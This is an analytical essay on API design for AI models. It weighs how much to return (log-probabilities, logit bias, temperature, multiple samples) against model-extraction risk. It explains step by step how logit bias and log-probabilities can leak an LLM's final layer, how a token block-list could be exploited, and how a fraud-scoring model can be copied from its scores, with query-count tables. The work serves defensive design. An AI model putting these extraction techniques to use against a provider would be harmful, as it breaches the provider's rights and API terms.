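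Providers of open-weight models have no parameters to protect by withholding log-probabilities, since anyone can download the weights. Yet only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities in 2025. Customers could use log-probabilities to check whether a provider is serving the model they are paying for, and 34 of the 37 changes the researchers suspected were to open-weight models.

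## Choosing how much an API should return

The largest American AI companies have mostly stopped returning log-probabilities from their newest models. OpenAI's chat API reference, *Create chat completion*, still describes an option that returns up to 20 log-probabilities at each position, and a logit bias of −100 to 100 on any token. But according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, developers must not request log-probabilities from GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the previous generation allows them only with reasoning turned off, which is possible for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

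Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini, then withdrew them from newer models. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives per token. In a later forum thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, customers reported that previously working requests to two Gemini 3 models had begun to fail that day. J_Kvt asked in another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

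| Models | Log-probabilities | Temperature setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | None | Not accepted |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Not accepted |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 per position, with reasoning off | 0 to 2, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 models | None | Discouraged |
| Gemini 4 models | Not mentioned in the migration guide | Developers must remove it |

Neither OpenAI guide lists logit bias among the settings to remove. Google Cloud's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese guide to Gemini's generation settings, omits both logit bias and log-probabilities, although a version of the English guide describes log-probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models return only text. DeepSeek was returning the top 20 log-probabilities when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in 2025. The chat API from Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, includes both log-probabilities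 and logit bias.

Fear of extraction may not be the main reason for these withdrawals. OpenAI and Google also dropped the temperature setting from these models, and Google Cloud explains that newer Gemini models manage their own sampling. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer quoted an error message that gave the reason as "not supported with reasoning models". None of these documents mentions copying.

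Customers who rely on log-probabilities have fewer options each year. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Researchers used these models in the studies of medical confidence and model changes.

### What OpenAI changed after the 2024 attack

The attack on OpenAI's final layers depended on the API adding the user's bias to the logits before computing the log-probabilities, which let a user pull any token into the top five. After the disclosure, OpenAI changed the API so that the bias affects only which token the model picks, not the list of log-probabilities returned.

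In the earlier toy model, a bias of 6 on "fox" pushed "dog" out of the top two and revealed the logit of "fox". With OpenAI's change, the model would still answer "fox", but the list would show "cat" and "dog" with their original values.

The API could still leak the chosen token's log-probability, because a user could force any token with a bias of 100 and read its original log-probability, one token per query. OpenAI's reference page describes a rule that prevents this, whether or not that is its purpose. The API gives the chosen token's log-probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns −9999.

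The slower attack uses only the chosen token, not the list of log-probabilities, and takes about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both log-probabilities and bias cuts the cost about tenfold. OpenAI's change therefore made extraction more expensive, but not impossible, on models that accept a bias.

The newest models also make extraction harder. The label attack works best when the API always picks the most likely token, which customers can't request without a temperature setting. When two tokens are almost equally likely, random sampling could return either, so the extractor has to repeat each query. Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem because it can differ between calls. The final answer then follows different text each time, so the extractor can't combine queries as if they came from the same hidden state.

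### Why the settings have to be judged together

A top-5 list with no adjustable bias reveals very little about the final layer, however many prompts the extractor sends. If the model has a hidden dimension of 4,096, each new prompt gives five equations but adds a hidden state with 4,096 unknown entries. The final matrix stays the same and adds no new unknowns, but the total number of unknowns still grows about 800 times as fast as the number of equations. A top-20 list is hardly different, because it gives only 20 equations for every 4,096 new unknowns.

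An adjustable bias removes this protection because it lets the extractor ask many questions about one hidden state. Finding a width of 4,096 takes about 16.8 million logits, and the number of queries depends on how the settings combine:

| What the API returns | What the user can change | Queries to find the width |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | Nothing | Not possible this way |
| Top 5 | The returned list, through a bias | 4.2 million |
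| The chosen token's value, at any rank | The chosen token, through a bias | 16.8 million |
| A value for each token of a text the user supplies | The text | 16.8 million |
| The chosen token, with or without an unchanging top 5 | The chosen token, through a bias | 62 million |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most for design. Both APIs return five numbers per answer, so they would seem equally safe under a rule based only on that count.

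The first row applies to an extractor who knows nothing else about the hidden states. If a company retrains only the last layer of a public model, anyone can compute the hidden states from the public weights. Each returned value then gives an equation whose only unknowns are the private layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on such models. Even with these models, a top-5 list without a bias would omit tokens that never reach the top five.

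The number of answers an API can return per request also affects the cost of extraction, though it may seem unrelated to log-probabilities. OpenAI's reference page lists a limit of 128 sampled answers per request. An earlier example needed 9,900 one-token answers to estimate a 1% probability, which cost $3.09 at GPT-4.1's prices. If OpenAI charges for the prompt once per request, 78 requests would supply the same answers for about 14 cents. Honest researchers and extractors would benefit equally. Google Cloud tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove any setting for more than one answer per request, so they have to pay for the prompt with every answer.

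Temperature has a similar effect. In the earlier theoretical example of estimating logits from samples, raising the temperature to 2, OpenAI's maximum, would reduce the factor of 485 million to about 88,000. Carlini and colleagues also warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could reveal logits.

### Returning fewer numbers

Returning only labels is the simplest restriction. Copying a small classifier then takes many more queries, often 20 to 100 times as many in the 2016 experiments, and the extractor can't learn the scale of a linear model's weights. The restriction does little against someone who trains a language model on another model's text. Honest customers lose confidence scores and an easy way to monitor the model. If the provider leaves logit bias switched on, an extractor can still recover logits that honest customers can't see. In a test that a customer posted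 in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one chat model accepted logit bias but refused log-probabilities.

A provider could instead return only the log-probability of the chosen token. This is enough to flag many doubtful answers, and if users can't set a logit bias, it gives an extractor even less information than a top-5 list. It doesn't help a customer who wants to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

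Many researchers instead want the log-probability of each token in a text they supply. OpenAI's API once returned this if the user requested log-probabilities and turned on "echo", a setting that repeats the prompt in the answer. In 2023 OpenAI barred the combination but allowed each setting alone. One reason to restrict this access is that an extractor can keep a prompt fixed, append a different token each time, and collect one logit per query without using logit bias. Returning only the total for the whole text wouldn't prevent this, since subtracting the totals for two texts that differ only in the last token gives the difference between those tokens' logits.

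Capping the list at k tokens works well for large language models, provided that users can't change which tokens appear. The exact cap then has little effect on whether someone can extract the final layer. Raising it from five to 20 still leaves an extractor thousands of equations short, and gives customers room for ten digits or several candidate labels. A longer list does give someone distilling the model somewhat more to train on. In a classifier with three classes, a cap of two still reveals all three probabilities, because they sum to one.

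Rounding is harder to recommend for either kind of model. Extractors can get around it on small linear models, and an unbiased top-k list already protects a language model's final layer. Rounding disrupts exact recovery of small ReLU networks, but those attacks already take so many resources that few providers would need the extra protection. Rounding also removes detail that customers often need.

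### Restricting what users can change

Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities. This would stop the 4.2-million-query attack in the table, but not the one that takes 62 million. It would also block requests from people who need both, such as a researcher who forces a model to answer "yes" or "no" and wants to know how likely each answer was. Under OpenAI's actual change, that researcher can still send both settings and read the original log-probabilities, as long as both words are on the returned list.

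Removing logit bias would block the label attack too. But Carlini and colleagues note that developers use the setting to constrain a model's output and to imitate the effect of retraining it. As a compromise, they propose a block-list that lets users ban tokens but not favour them, and they say this would still prevent their attack.

That holds only if the ban doesn't affect the returned log-probabilities. Suppose the API for the toy model removes banned tokens and then recomputes the rest. Banning "owl" raises the log-probability of "cat" from −0.3538 to −0.3490, because the remaining probabilities must still add up to 1. The size of the rise gives the probability of "owl":

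p(owl) = 1 − exp(−0.3538 + 0.3490) ≈ 0.005

This is nearly the same as their own attack with a bias of −1, and it is just as imprecise for unlikely tokens. But an extractor could also ban all but one of the most likely tokens and see which others take their place, getting several logits per query until the block-list is full. A provider that adopts a block-list therefore also needs OpenAI's rule of computing the returned numbers before applying the user's restrictions. With that rule and no random sampling, repeatedly banning the top token reveals only the order of the tokens.

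A provider could also limit queries. The extractor needs at least as many logits per prompt as the model has hidden dimensions, so Carlini and colleagues consider allowing only h/5 biased queries per prompt, where h is the smallest width the provider wants to protect. For a width of 4,096, the limit would be 819 queries, which few honest users would notice.

This limit is hard to enforce. The provider has to store every user's prompts, and two accounts sharing the work could still get past the limit of 819. To prevent that, the provider would have to pool all customers' records, which creates a privacy risk. The limit also can't depend on each model's true width, or anyone who found the limit could work out the width.

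A daily cap is easier to run but much more restrictive. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a customer reported reaching Gemini 1.5 Flash's daily maximum for requests with log-probabilities after three calls. At that rate, a researcher would need almost 13 years to run the 14,000 questions of MMLU once. Such a cap stops an extractor with one account, but it also stops nearly everyone else.

Providers can look for suspicious patterns of queries instead of blocking particular settings. Carlini and colleagues were not optimistic that detection would work, because attackers had often defeated earlier detectors.

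### Changing the output layer, or who gets access

A provider could split the final layer into two matrices with a non-linear function between them. The first matrix would expand the hidden state to more entries than the vocabulary has tokens. The format of the API's answers would stay the same.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the last matrix would have over 10 billion entries, compared with about 410 million for an ordinary model with a width of 4,096, and the model would have to do the extra computation for every token. It is hard to see why a company would do this to protect a layer when it could stop the bias from affecting the list. Adding noisy extra dimensions takes far less computation, but it mainly disguises the width.

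The most useful outputs for research are also among the riskier ones, so a provider could give fuller access only to vetted researchers. It could score supplied text for approved researchers who agree not to rebuild or publish parameters, and tie their queries to a named person. Companies already run approval schemes for other purposes, such as Google Cloud's Fairwind Program, which approves cybersecurity work for access to special versions of Gemini 4. The 2024 attack was also a small case of vetted access, since Carlini and colleagues attacked only models they had advance permission to attack.

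The weakness of vetted access is that the company chooses who can examine its models. It can refuse critics or take months to reply, and a customer who suspects that a model has changed may not qualify as a researcher. Vetted access is a reasonable way to offer scoring of supplied text, but it would be a poor substitute for the short lists that ordinary customers use to check answers.

### A fraud score with 40 features

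Suppose a company sells a fraud score that it computes by logistic regression from 40 features. A customer who knows the features and receives precise scores needs 41 transactions to solve for every weight. These can be ordinary purchases, as long as they differ enough.

| What the customer sees | Queries | Time at 1,000 a day | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise score | 41 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
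| Score rounded to two decimals | At least 124 | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| Decision only, theoretical minimum | At least 820 | 20 hours | 8 days |
| Decision only, 2005 method | About 2,050 | 2 days | 3 weeks |

A rate limit low enough to prevent extraction from scores would make the service useless to a shop with more than a few sales a day. Rounding the scores would delay extraction by a few hours. Raising prices doesn't help either. Tramèr and colleagues found that 1,000 queries to BigML cost between $0.10 and $5 in 2016, so 41 queries cost 21 cents or less. To recover a development cost of $100,000 from someone who buys only 41 answers, the company would have to charge about $2,400 for each.

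Returning only decisions does more to protect the model, mainly by making extraction easier to detect, more than by adding the time shown in the table. Bisection needs transactions very close to the decision boundary, and normal shopping rarely produces a series of purchases that differ by a cent. The provider can look for such a series, but it would have nothing unusual to look for if 41 ordinary sales were enough to extract the model.

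The provider can also hide the features. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, where the customer supplies the feature values, from indirect ones, where the customer sends raw data and the service computes the features. If half of the 40 features come from the provider's own records of past fraud, the customer can't write down the equations. The protection is incomplete, because Tramèr and colleagues also worked out some of the hidden processing in live services. But hiding features makes the otherwise easy equation-solving attack harder, and customers still get a precise score.

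What an API should return depends on who receives it. A shop may need a probability to calculate its expected loss, while the buyer needs to know only whether the payment went through. The API provider can give the shop the probability and show the buyer only the decision. The provider should then assume that any shop with the feature values can copy the model, and should rely on contracts, fresh data and its private features for its advantage.

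### A large language model

The trade-off is very different for a large language model, because the known attack on log-probabilities recovers only the last layer. That attack needs a way to query the same hidden state repeatedly, which a top-20 list without logit bias doesn't provide. Such a list also contains too few values for the attack that reconstructs hidden prompts from thousands of log-probabilities per position, although 20 values can still reveal some properties of the input.

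Distillation is the larger threat, and it works on text. Log-probabilities add much less to it than full reasoning does. A provider that wants to make copying harder would therefore do better to start with measures such as limiting the reasoning it displays and blocking the fake accounts that copiers use to collect text, rather than with restricting log-probabilities.

For a model that answers without reasoning, an API could sensibly return a top-20 list that no bias or block-list can change, and include the chosen token's value only if that token is on the list. This is close to what OpenAI's documentation describes for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. If the provider keeps logit bias, the label attack on the final layer remains possible even if the API does not return the list.

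When a model hides its reasoning, returning the log-probabilities of its final answer is less risky, because the model is harder to extract, but also less useful, because those log-probabilities are less informative. Customers might still use them to compare labels or notice a change in the model, but they would lose less without them than they would have in 2023.

### How much to return by default

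One position is that an API should return the minimum each customer needs, and that a customer who wants more detail should say why. Carlini and colleagues describe log-probabilities and logit bias as seemingly innocuous, yet together they can leak a model's last layer. Other combinations may turn out to be just as revealing. Extraction methods also tend to improve, as the label attacks on linear models did after 2005. A provider can add an output later if customers ask for it, but it can't recall answers it has already sent.

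Opponents argue that these restrictions mainly hurt people who follow the rules. A copier who loses log-probabilities can still use the model's text output, while a researcher may need thousands of samples to estimate a number the API used to return. Sudden withdrawals also break working products. One customer in the thread about Gemini 3 had a classifier that used the top five log-probabilities, and it stopped working although the customer had changed nothing. Carlini and colleagues had more reason than most to favour restrictions, but they doubted that providers could hide logits completely in the long run, because the public wants them and attackers can infer them in other ways.

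The case for returning as little as possible is convincing for small models whose customers need only a decision, because confidence scores make these models easier to extract and the customers can do without them. It is also convincing where callers can adjust settings to multiply what an answer reveals. It is much weaker for large language models that return short lists of token probabilities callers can't alter. No attack described so far recovers the final layer from such lists alone, and the lists have well-established uses.

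The remaining doubt is about distillation, because the best comparisons of training on text with training on probabilities did not quite match copying through an API. Training copies on a large model's own replies, with and without its unbiased top-20 lists, would show more directly what a provider gains by withholding those lists.
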